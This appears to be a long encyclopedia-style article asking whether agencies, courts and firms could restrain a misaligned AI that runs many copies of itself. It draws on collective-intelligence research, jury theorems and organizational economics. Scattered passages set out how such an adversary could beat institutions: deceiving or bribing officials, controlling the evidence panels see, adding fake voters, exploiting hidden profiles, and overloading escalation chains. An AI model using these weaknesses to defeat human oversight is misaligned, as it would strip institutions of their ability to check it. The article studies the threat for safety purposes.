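# Collective institutional intelligence versus a single highly capable adversary

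## The argument that institutions outthink any individual, and why AI may be different

Collective institutional intelligence is the ability of agencies, courts, firms and markets to solve problems and make decisions that no single member could manage alone. An institution here is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles through which many people make decisions. Its collective ability is what those people can achieve by pooling their knowledge and effort, minus whatever is lost in combining them. Political theorists and economists have studied such pooling for centuries. It has more recently become a topic in AI safety, because societies also use institutions to restrain clever and dangerous people, and companies that break the rules. The question is whether institutions could also restrain a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

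Such a system would be an adversary, meaning a single actor, human or AI, whose goals conflict with the institution's and who acts to defeat it. Institutions have long tended to defeat human adversaries. How far that record applies to AI depends on why they win.

### The argument in premises

The usual explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. People are of roughly similar ability.
2. An institution combines the abilities of many people.
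3. No single person therefore outmatches the combination.
4. The institution can therefore check a dangerous person.

Hobbes made much of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that nature has made people so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He found "a greater equality amongst men than that of strength" in the faculties of the mind. Hobbes was describing life without a government, but institutions rely on the same mechanism, in which a coalition of ordinary people beats an exceptional individual. The strong can form coalitions too. If a fraudster has a company or a general has an army, the argument has to be about many institutions against one.

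AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several reasons a group can be so much more capable than its members: there are more people to do the work, they can specialize and teach one another, their random errors average out, and they catch one another's mistakes. In the small-group experiments it surveys, groups mostly did better than individuals.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) puts more weight on accumulated discoveries. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can have drinks sent from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of other people, who shared and saved their discoveries, and from far better means of coordination. Grace also cites the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand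 people several years, even though John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability, worked on it. Grace reckons that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

That factor holds only where many contributions add up. Grace concedes an exception for work that depends on the few most capable people in a field. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but none can solve a problem of difficulty 10. Society cannot solve it either, so the first AI that can will have surpassed everyone together by being only slightly better than the best human. The argument that many people are stronger than any one mind is therefore more secure for some kinds of task than for others.

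### What changes when the adversary can be many

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Training is slow and expensive, but once it is finished, many sufficiently powerful computers can run copies of the model at the same time. The copies start with the same knowledge and skills, and each works on its own task.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes how much this differs from anything in human organizations. Operators can duplicate a copy's memory as well as its weights, so that a new copy starts with everything the old one has learned on the job. They can pause copies, restore them from a backup, and start more as needed. Faster or more plentiful hardware can speed up the copies' internal processing. Copies of the same model can also share learning directly,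 by exchanging the numerical adjustments that change a model in training, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words.

A human conspirator must find accomplices, pay them and trust them not to talk. An AI with access to enough computing power could run copies of itself instead of recruiting, and the copies might well share its goals because they are the same model. Institutions still combine many people, but an opponent like this also combines many agents, so it no longer follows that the institution is the stronger of the two. If each copy is also more capable than any person, the premise that individuals on both sides are roughly equal in ability fails as well.

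Grace's argument allows for this. It holds that greater intelligence will not produce society-level accomplishments unless the entity operates at the scale of a society, which a large enough population of copies might do. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. But they might lack standing, because much of a person's power comes from rights, money, employment and other people's trust, and humans may decline to give AI systems any of these. The premises concern only thinking power, which is just part of what an institution brings to a contest.

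### Which form of superintelligence an institution has

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed the human mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

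Institutions come closest to collective superintelligence but fall short of it, because Bostrom sets the threshold far above today's human groups. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such jobs divide into human-sized pieces that people can do in parallel. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and the site estimates that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity in Einstein's place. The physics example is an untested intuition, but it illustrates where adding people may stop helping.

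An institution can respond quickly to a threat its members have foreseen, but they need time to work out a response to a new one together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any individual would. Anything the organization's intelligence adds comes through procedures and incentives that people worked out over months or years beforehand.

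The guide also suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. The collective needs a task that can be divided, and communication between its parts adds overhead. Its one apparent advantage is diversity, but a single fast system could in principle try varied approaches one after another. Whether actual AI systems have that variety is an empirical question. In any case, an AI with many fast copies could be both collective and fast.

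### Two ways to measure an AI against a group

Bostrom's categories give no scale, but *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) proposes one based on time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most mental work. Ngo defines a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI can recognize objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI can sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI can found a company or write a large piece of software. To cover groups, Ngo defines a (*t*,*n*)-AGI as a system that outperforms any group of *n* humans working together on a task for time *t*. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

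The framework deliberately leaves open how many copies the AI runs and for how long, so it can be used to compare everything the AI can bring to a task with everything the group can. A year may not be long enough to capture what people do. Ngo holds that longer projects almost always break down into parts that do not require the full context. In the comments on the post, one reader described spending a month or two designing a new kind of laser sensor and building up a web of concepts about it that no existing text contained. Such work is hard to divide among colleagues or copies of an AI.

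Genewein and colleagues set a different bar. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. To give the definition some flavor, they ask for at least the following:

- The human side consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation.
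- These experts work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010.
- The AI reliably outperforms them, and needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

Without the date, a human group with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, so no AI would ever count as superhuman.

DeepMind's bar amounts to several hundred thousand person-years of work by experts, and Ngo's to eight billion by all of humanity. But DeepMind's experts have ten years to build on their earlier work, while humanity has only one year in Ngo's version, and for some problems the extra years will matter more than the extra billions of people.

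Neither threshold establishes whether a system would defeat an institution in practice. Real agencies coordinate imperfectly, rarely put everyone on one problem, and have tools that did not exist in 2010. A system well short of DeepMind's definition might defeat a particular regulator, and a system that meets it might still face an institution with capable AI of its own. Genewein and colleagues also note an intermediate case, a system that matches but does not surpass human experts across a broad range of tasks. This case may be the most instructive for institutions, since any advantage the system has must come from numbers, speed and coordination.

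### Are corporations and states already superintelligent?

If institutions are superintelligent, people have lived alongside superintelligence for a long time and have mostly coped. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang likened superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism because both relentlessly optimize for one goal. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) criticized Chiang's article but accepted the resemblance, and classed corporations and future AI together as non-human optimizers.

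Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further, arguing that "the real superintelligences already surround us" in the form of religions, corporations, markets and democracies (abstract for the talk *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, his reason is that such systems have capabilities that individuals lack. His example is kaizen, the Japanese system of factory improvement, in which managers gave line workers selected information about the wider production process, which let them improve their own step. Weyl wants engineers to treat AI as an extension of such systems rather than a rival to them.

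Weyl's threshold is low, since even a pub quiz team has capabilities that its members lack. If intelligence is social, a population of AI copies may also have a good deal of it, so the social view does not inherently favor humans. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a *Science* essay that takes a similar view, cites findings that advanced models internally simulate interactions among several agents and reason more accurately as a result.

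Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, sets a much higher threshold in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient, relative to some observer, if it never makes an error that the observer can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means that the observer cannot tell in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong. Instrumental efficiency means that the agent's strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of. Yudkowsky uses chess as an example. When a strong program makes a move that looks odd to an ordinary player, the player should assume that it serves the program's goal at least as well as any move the player could find.

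Nobody assumes that a corporation always chooses the best available strategy. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake. The mistake persisted because those investors could not profit by correcting it. Short-term prices in large markets do come close to epistemic efficiency, but markets set prices rather than choose strategies, and nobody knows how to pay a market to design the best possible nuclear plant. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

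One reader replied beneath the article that efficiency means being smarter in every way, and that a system can be dangerous or economically important long before that. A commenter at AI Impacts replied that efficiency is relative. A corporation may be less efficient than the market and still outthink the people trying to constrain it. Both replies seem right, and they limit what we can conclude from Yudkowsky's definition. Neither undermines the observation about visible mistakes, which matters for a different reason: an adversary can exploit an error that outsiders can predict and insiders do not correct.

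Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, takes a position between Weyl's and Yudkowsky's. SpaceX designs better rockets than any one engineer could, because specialists in engines, aerodynamics and structures each do their own part. This produces a mind broader than any person's, but no better within each specialty than its best specialist. For tasks that do not divide, such as finding a good strategy, a group can collect suggestions and keep the best one. Miles models the quality of one person's idea as a random draw from a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. For *n* independent people the expected quality of the best idea grows only at about the rate of

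100 + 20 × √(2 ln *n*).

The exact expected values are about 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand, so going from a hundred people to a thousand adds about fifteen points. The averages that Miles quotes from a simulation are lower, but they level off in the same way as the group grows.

Even this overstates the group's ability, because it treats people's ideas as independent and assumes that those in charge recognize the best idea when they hear it. Miles's counterexample to the second assumption is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Human experts took the move for a mistake, and a committee of them would have voted it down. The objection is much weaker for checkable tasks, where people can easily and reliably test a proposed answer, such as a formal proof or a program with tests. A group can then accept an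 idea that none of its members would have judged promising. Many decisions that agencies and courts make, such as whether to believe a witness, cannot be tested this way.

People and other organized groups keep corporations more or less under control. Grace uses this against the standard case for AI catastrophe, which seems to apply equally to corporations and so would wrongly predict catastrophe from them too. Grace notes that a defender could reply that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart enough or not coherent enough. Copies of a capable AI might differ from corporations in each of these respects.

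The disagreement therefore comes down to four questions that the word "superintelligence" tends to conflate. The first is how much stronger a group of people is than its best member when they vote, divide up work or trade. The second is whether copies of one model pool their judgments as well as different people do, or make the same mistakes, so that ten thousand copies are worth only a few independent judges. The third is which side can finish a round of thinking and acting before the other responds. The fourth is whether the adversary has to outthink the institution at all, or can deceive, bribe or divide the people in it until their pooled capacity no longer works against the adversary.

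## How averaging and voting make a group more accurate than its members

Averaging and voting are the simplest ways for a group to pool its judgments, since the members don't have to divide up work or even meet. The group can be more accurate than its members because their mistakes partly cancel. It gains less when those mistakes are similar, and beyond a certain size, adding members hardly helps.

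### How errors cancel

Suppose a hundred people estimate the weight of a crate that weighs 200 kilograms. Each person's error has two parts. One is personal, so some people guess too high and others too low. The other is a bias that everyone shares, perhaps because the crate looks lighter than it is. If the personal errors are typically about 20 kilograms and independent of one another, they largely cancel out and contribute only about 20 / √100 = 2 kilograms of error to the average. Averaging does not reduce the shared bias. If everyone tends to guess 10 kilograms too low, the average guess of a million people will also be about 10 kilograms too low.

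The kind of average matters too. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006, which was 198. The ordinary mean of the first guesses was 838, because a few guesses were far too high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives very high ones less weight, was 174. Over all six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the mean was closer in 77% of cases. Pollsters have to choose the kind of average without knowing the answer, and a poor choice can waste most of the group's knowledge.

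### Condorcet's jury theorem

Votes between two options cancel errors in much the same way. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the basic result in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, it rests on these assumptions:

- The group decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct by some standard outside the vote.
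- Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
- The members are statistically independent, so that learning that one of them is right makes it no more likely that another is.

The majority therefore becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 100%. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted slightly toward the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely the right answer is to come up in most of them.

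If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of nine such judges is right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Of the 101, about 61 will vote correctly on average, give or take five, so the majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes drops to 50 or fewer, which is about twice the usual fluctuation below the average.

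Weaker judges can reach the same standard, but it takes far more of them. If each is right only 51% of the time, a group needs about 10,500 members for its majority to be right 98% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority less accurate. A majority of 101 judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 2% of the time, so picking one judge at random would be more accurate.

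### What correlated errors cost

The assumption that votes are independent is the weak point. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but the same things may still influence both voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples shared evidence, such as a witness's report, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as heat or noise. A lying witness who has fooled one judge has probably fooled others too.

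A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose that each of *N* people makes an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between two people's errors is on average *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*) / *N*.

For *M* independent people it would be σ² / *M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the actual group:

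effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*).

With *r* = 0.1, the 101 judges are equivalent to 101 / 11, or about nine, independent ones. A panel of nine independent judges is right about 73% of the time, so a correlation that many people would call weak removes most of what the panel gained from its size. Recruiting more judges hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is 10 here, as *N* grows but never exceeds it.

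| Average correlation *r* | Effective number of 101 judges | Effective number of 10,001 judges | Ceiling (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 10,001 | none |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If copies of a single AI model make very similar mistakes, even a large group of them could count as little more than one independent judge. The same limit applies to human institutions. A profession whose members all trained on the same textbooks may contain fewer independent judges than its size suggests.

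The formula is exact for averages but approximate for majority votes, which depend on the pattern of the correlation as well as its strength. Suppose 30% of cases are misleading, and each judge is right 75% of the time in ordinary cases and 25% of the time in misleading ones. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 judges will almost always be right in the ordinary cases and almost always wrong in the misleading ones, so it is right 70% of the time. The correlation here is about 0.22, so the formula gives an effective number of 4.4, which would make the majority right about two-thirds of the time. In the misleading cases, the large panel does worse than a single judge, who is right a quarter of the time. An adversary who controls what evidence the panel sees, or who can add fake voters to it, would benefit from making such cases more common.

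The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group becomes infallible. That conclusion assumes that voters are independent and that each is right more than half the time. Independence is plausible only if one holds fixed all the influences that voters share, but under some combinations of those influences most people will be wrong, so the second assumption fails. The more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable can survive on weaker assumptions.

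### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page expresses the value of disagreement as an equation, which Lorenz and colleagues use to analyze their data:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity.

Crowd error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between the members' estimates and the truth. Diversity is the variance of the estimates, which is their mean squared distance from the group's average.

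Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their average guess is 105, which is off by 5, while the best individual guess is off by 10. The three guesses differ from 105 by 25, 5 and 20, and the squares of those differences average 350. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus this average squared difference, or 375 − 350 = 25.

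Because the identity is algebraic, it holds for any set of numbers, even if the guesses are biased or correlated. By this measure, the group never does worse than its average member, though it may well do worse than its best one. The identity does not show that more disagreement would help. If the third person guesses 155 instead of 125, diversity rises from 350 to 950, but average individual error rises from 375 to 1,175, and the crowd's error rises from 25 to 225. A wild guess also adds to diversity, but diversity helps when it comes from people who know different things.

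### Can a diverse team beat the best?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a much bolder claim, about solving problems rather than estimating quantities. They argued that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best performers. They supported this with a computer simulation and a theorem, and Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

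In the simulation, 2,000 points lie in a circle, each with a random value, and the goal is to find the highest. A problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20, such as 12, 4, 13. This solver checks the value 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then checks 4 places ahead, then 13, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and a solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. Ten random solvers working together reached higher values than the ten with the greatest individual ability.

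Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, reran the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and got the same result, but denied that it had much to do with diversity. She also showed that the theorem is false as printed, using a counterexample with four points, two of which have equal values. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but the repaired version nearly restates its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that all the solvers together always find the highest point, that the best solver alone sometimes fails, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy.

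Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose faces stand for six solvers, of which number 1 is the best. A team chosen by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and a team with all six always succeeds. A second team consists of the fifty best results from 10,000 rolls. Its members will all be copies of number 1, so it sometimes fails. The random team wins only because it contains the best solver as well as the other five. No employer chooses between applicants this way, and Thompson concludes that the theorem has no application to real people.

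Her data also suggest that the random team wins the simulation because it has more distinct step lengths. A solver's stopping points depend only on which three step lengths it has, not on their order. Three of the ten best solvers in her run had 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, so as teammates they amount to one solver. If a team keeps going until none of its members can improve, only the number of distinct step lengths across the team matters. The ten best had ten, and the sample random team she prints had nineteen.

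This also weakens one of Thompson's arguments. She built teams with the highest possible diversity score and found that they did worse than a typical random team. But Hong and Page's score counts the solvers 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they always get stuck in the same places. A better measure of diversity might have given a different result.

Later work on the model partly supports each side. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes the same mechanism in general terms. The best searchers tend to resemble one another, while a varied team explores more ground and its members are less likely to all get stuck at once. The paper adds that this requires many possible ways of searching and a rugged landscape, in which good solutions lie scattered among bad ones. In simulations on smoother landscapes, where neighboring points have similar values,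 teams of the best searchers did better. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of the original models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

A narrower point still holds, which is that a team gains little from a member who gets stuck wherever its other members do. Thompson notes that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate one another exactly, so ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. An adversary made of AI copies fits the theorem's strange assumptions more closely than any human workforce does, although the copies can also divide the work among themselves.

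### When people see one another's answers

Members of real institutions read the same reports and hear one another's opinions, which should make their errors more alike. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with their Zurich students, who sat at separate computers in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw either the group's average answer, everyone's answers, or none of the others' answers. They earned money only for answers close to the truth, not for agreeing with the group.

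When students saw other people's estimates, their guesses converged strongly, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and sometimes outside it. These students nevertheless became more confident than those who had not seen others' estimates.

The word "undermine" in the paper's title is arguably too strong for this. By Page's identity, if diversity falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount as diversity. The students did learn from one another, even though the crowd did not improve. But the crowd became less useful to an outsider. A minister who hears twelve similar and confident answers may take the agreement as strong evidence, when the advisers have mostly been listening to one another.

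Other experiments found that contact can make the crowd itself more accurate. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) had about 1,400 online workers estimate correlations from scatter plots over twenty rounds, mostly in groups of twelve. Some members saw much clearer plots than others, though nobody knew who. In some groups, each person saw the answers of three fixed neighbors. In others, people learned after each round how well everyone had done and could choose which three to follow. The groups that could choose made 18% smaller errors overall, and 40% smaller errors after they had several rounds to adjust. Their collective estimates were more accurate than those of their best members. But much of this depended on feedback. When the researchers made the feedback noisier in a simulation, the advantage shrank until the groups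 did no better than unconnected individuals. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day, but a regulator may wait years to learn whether an approval was a mistake and may never learn whether a rejection was.

The distribution of the first guesses also matters. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. Groups did better with equal influence among members when the guesses were spread fairly evenly around their center, but better with unequal influence when a few guesses were enormous, as with the Swiss crime figures. An equal average gives full weight to the wildest guesses, while a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one. Most of the tasks were of this second kind, which helps explain why earlier studies had disagreed.

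Conversation may help a group more than exchanging numbers does. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people in an auditorium to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Each person answered alone, and then groups of five had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Averaging the answers of four groups, or twenty people, gave about half the error of averaging 1,400 independent first guesses. A second try without discussion improved the crowd's accuracy by less than 3%, so extra thinking time does not explain the result.

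Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. The agreed answers were also less biased than the average of the members' first guesses. A shared bias is the one kind of error that adding people cannot remove. In a follow-up experiment, participants mostly said they had reached agreement by sharing arguments and reasoning together. An institution might get much of this benefit by having several small teams discuss a question separately and then pooling their answers. However, the evidence comes from trivia questions on which no participant had a reason to mislead the others.

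### Options that nobody has thought of

Averaging can produce a number that nobody proposed, as when guesses of 80, 110 and 125 gave 105, but plans cannot be averaged, and a vote can only choose among the options on the ballot. Suppose each of 101 officials has an independent 1% chance of thinking of the right response to a new kind of attack. The chance that at least one thinks of it is about 64%, but if only one does, that official has one vote out of 101. Unless the others can check that the idea is right, they may reject it, as Go experts would have rejected move 37. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate.

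Discussion, unlike voting, can sometimes produce a correct answer that no member knew beforehand. Navajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups did this, presumably because the members held different parts of the argument. But someone still has to put those parts together before there is anything new to vote on. If no member can think of an answer to an adversary's strategy, alone or in discussion, adding more voters will not produce one.

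## How organizations divide work, and what coordination costs them

Agencies and firms mostly give different people different questions, unlike a vote, where everyone answers the same one. Dividing a job this way creates extra work, because people have to explain things to one another, wait for one another and combine their results.

### How a regulator reviews a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. The company's application describes its laboratory studies, clinical trials and manufacturing, and can run to more than 100,000 pages. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists the questions reviewers must settle, including whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and what the label should contain.

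The agency divides these questions among specialists. In an older description of the process, chemists, biologists and microbiologists examine the drug's ingredients, manufacturing and stability. Other reviewers study how the body processes the drug. Physicians assess the trials, and statisticians rerun the company's analyses. FDA says its drug center has a staff of more than 5,000, enough for some reviewers to spend years on one class of drugs and learn what usually goes wrong with it.

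Hard or disputed questions go up to a team leader, then to a director, and sometimes to a committee of outside experts. Reviewers also write down their findings and reasons, so the agency has a lasting record, unlike a crowd that meets once to vote. Someone who reviews a similar drug ten years later can look up which side effects appeared, and the agency turns recurring lessons into written guidance.

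Reviewers with different specialties check one another's work. A statistician may notice that a physician's favorable reading of a trial depends on ignoring the patients who dropped out, and an inspector may find that a factory does not match its paperwork. Because the reviewers examine different evidence, their errors should also be less correlated.

A regulator sometimes needs little analytical capacity to stop a company. In September 1960, an American company applied to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the agency, reviewed the application with a chemist and a pharmacologist. They found the evidence of safety inadequate, and Kelsey kept asking for more evidence for over a year despite the company's complaints. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth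 defects. Kelsey's team was small and had less information about thalidomide than the company did, but it prevailed because the company had to satisfy the agency before it could sell the drug.

### Passing hard problems upward

Why do organizations send hard problems up a chain instead of training everyone to solve them? Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, answered with a model that works as follows:

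1. Workers meet a stream of problems, some common and some rare. They produce something only when they or someone they ask can solve the problem.
2. Learning is costly, so workers learn to solve the common problems, which come up often enough to repay the effort.
3. A worker who is stuck can ask someone else. Answering takes up the helper's time, even if the helper turns out not to know the solution.
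4. It is hard to tell in advance who can solve an unfamiliar problem. Workers therefore pass it to specialists who have learned the next most common kinds, and the specialists pass whatever they cannot solve to a smaller group above them.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day, solves 80% of them, and passes the rest to a specialist, who spends a quarter of a day on each. A specialist can then support 20 workers, because 20 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1 day of work. If the specialists solve three-quarters of what reaches them, only 5% of the original problems go on to an expert, who can support 80 workers at the same rate. If the expert can solve everything that arrives, an organization with 80 workers, four specialists and one expert solves 80 problems a day, and only the expert has to learn the rarest problems. The same 85 people working alone, each with an ordinary worker's knowledge, would solve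 68.

Faster communication makes the hierarchy more useful. If answering a question took a specialist a tenth of a day, each specialist could support 50 workers. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a later version of the model to data on the earnings and organization of US lawyers, and estimated that hierarchy raised the profession's output by at least 30%. That estimate depends on the model being right, because the lawyers were not randomly assigned to flat and hierarchical firms. A survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, found that empirical work supported the importance of these organizational choices, but called that literature "nascent".

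In the model, problems arrive at random, but an adversary can choose which ones to send. If the share that needs the top expert doubles from 5% to 10%, the expert in the example gets two days' work every day. The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A reviewer who sees nothing odd in a fraudulent application will not pass it upward, however good the experts above are.

### What it costs to work together

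A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs. Five people have 10 links, fifty have 1,225, and 5,000 have about 12.5 million. Large organizations cope by leaving most of these links unused. If everyone except the head has one supervisor, 5,000 people need only 4,999 links, but a report may then pass through several people, each of whom shortens it.

Even a little time spent coordinating with each colleague adds up. Suppose everyone in a team spends 2% of their time keeping up with each colleague. Ten people then do as much work as 8.2 people who spend no time coordinating, and 25 people do as much as 13. Beyond 26 people, each new member reduces the team's total output, and a team of 51 spends all its time on communication. Real teams would reorganize long before that, but the calculation shows why doubling a team can achieve so little.

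Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, someone has to divide the tasks again, and more people have to keep each other informed. An agency that starts hiring only when a crisis arrives may have the same trouble. The law is a rule of thumb, and it applies less to work that divides cleanly, such as answering separate phone calls.

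People may also put in less effort when others share the work. Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups. In the figures usually cited from his 1913 report, eight people pulling together produced only about half the total force they could produce separately. Some of that loss comes from people pulling at slightly different moments. But in a 1974 experiment by Alan Ingham and colleagues, blindfolded people also pulled less hard when they wrongly believed others were pulling with them. *Matching or Crashing?* (2015), a study of online teams, cites the Ringelmann effect as a reason that individual performance falls as groups grow.

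Employees also have their own aims, which creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an agency, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, who wants different things and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. A reviewer may face public blame for approving a dangerous drug but probably not for delaying a useful one, because the patients who would have benefited rarely find out. Another reviewer may hope for a job at the company that makes the drug. Audits and supervision reduce these problems, but they take staff time, and auditors have their own career interests.

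### Facts that never reach the discussion

Even people who want the same thing can fail to combine what they know. Suppose four officials must decide which of two factories to inspect. All four know the same three reasons to suspect factory A. There are four equally good reasons to suspect factory B, but they are split among the officials, one each. Everyone therefore starts out favoring A, although the group's combined evidence points to B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

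Discussion tends not to reveal information that only one person has. If each of four officials has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up about 94% of the time, because any of them can raise it. A fact that only one knows will come up half the time. The four reasons to suspect B, each known to only one official, will all come up in only one discussion out of sixteen.

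In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups discussed far more shared information than unique information, and were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Jarrett (2009) describes another meta-analysis, of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, which also found that groups spent most of their time discussing what their members already knew.

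In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested whether groups choose badly because participants value different things or don't care enough about the answer. They gave each characteristic a numerical rating and paid people for choosing the best option, but groups still chose an inferior one most of the time. Groups in an earlier experiment of this kind did worse than random guessing. Memory seems to be part of the problem, since people cannot share a fact they have forgotten before the discussion starts.

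The FDA's procedures guard against some of this. A statistician must write a report on the evidence that the other reviewers have not examined, and the director knows whom to ask about it. Hidden-profile experiments overstate how often groups go wrong in ordinary life, because researchers design the task so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer. An adversary who knows what each official has seen could create the same conditions.

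### When groups beat their best member

An institution facing an exceptional opponent needs to know whether it can expect to outdo its own best member, or only its average one.

Marjorie Shaw's 1932 experiment compared people working alone with groups of four on logic puzzles. On three of the puzzles, individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 attempts (8%) and groups in 8 of 15 (53%), though there were only five groups. Groups would have done somewhat better even without talking, because if each person has an 8% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people working separately solves it is about 28%. AI Impacts notes that on two problems nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

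Donald Taylor and William Faust (1952) had 15 individuals, 15 pairs and 15 groups of four play Twenty Questions, in which players identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four needed about as many questions as pairs. Larger groups also used more person-minutes per problem, so an employer paying by the hour would have done better to give each person a separate problem.

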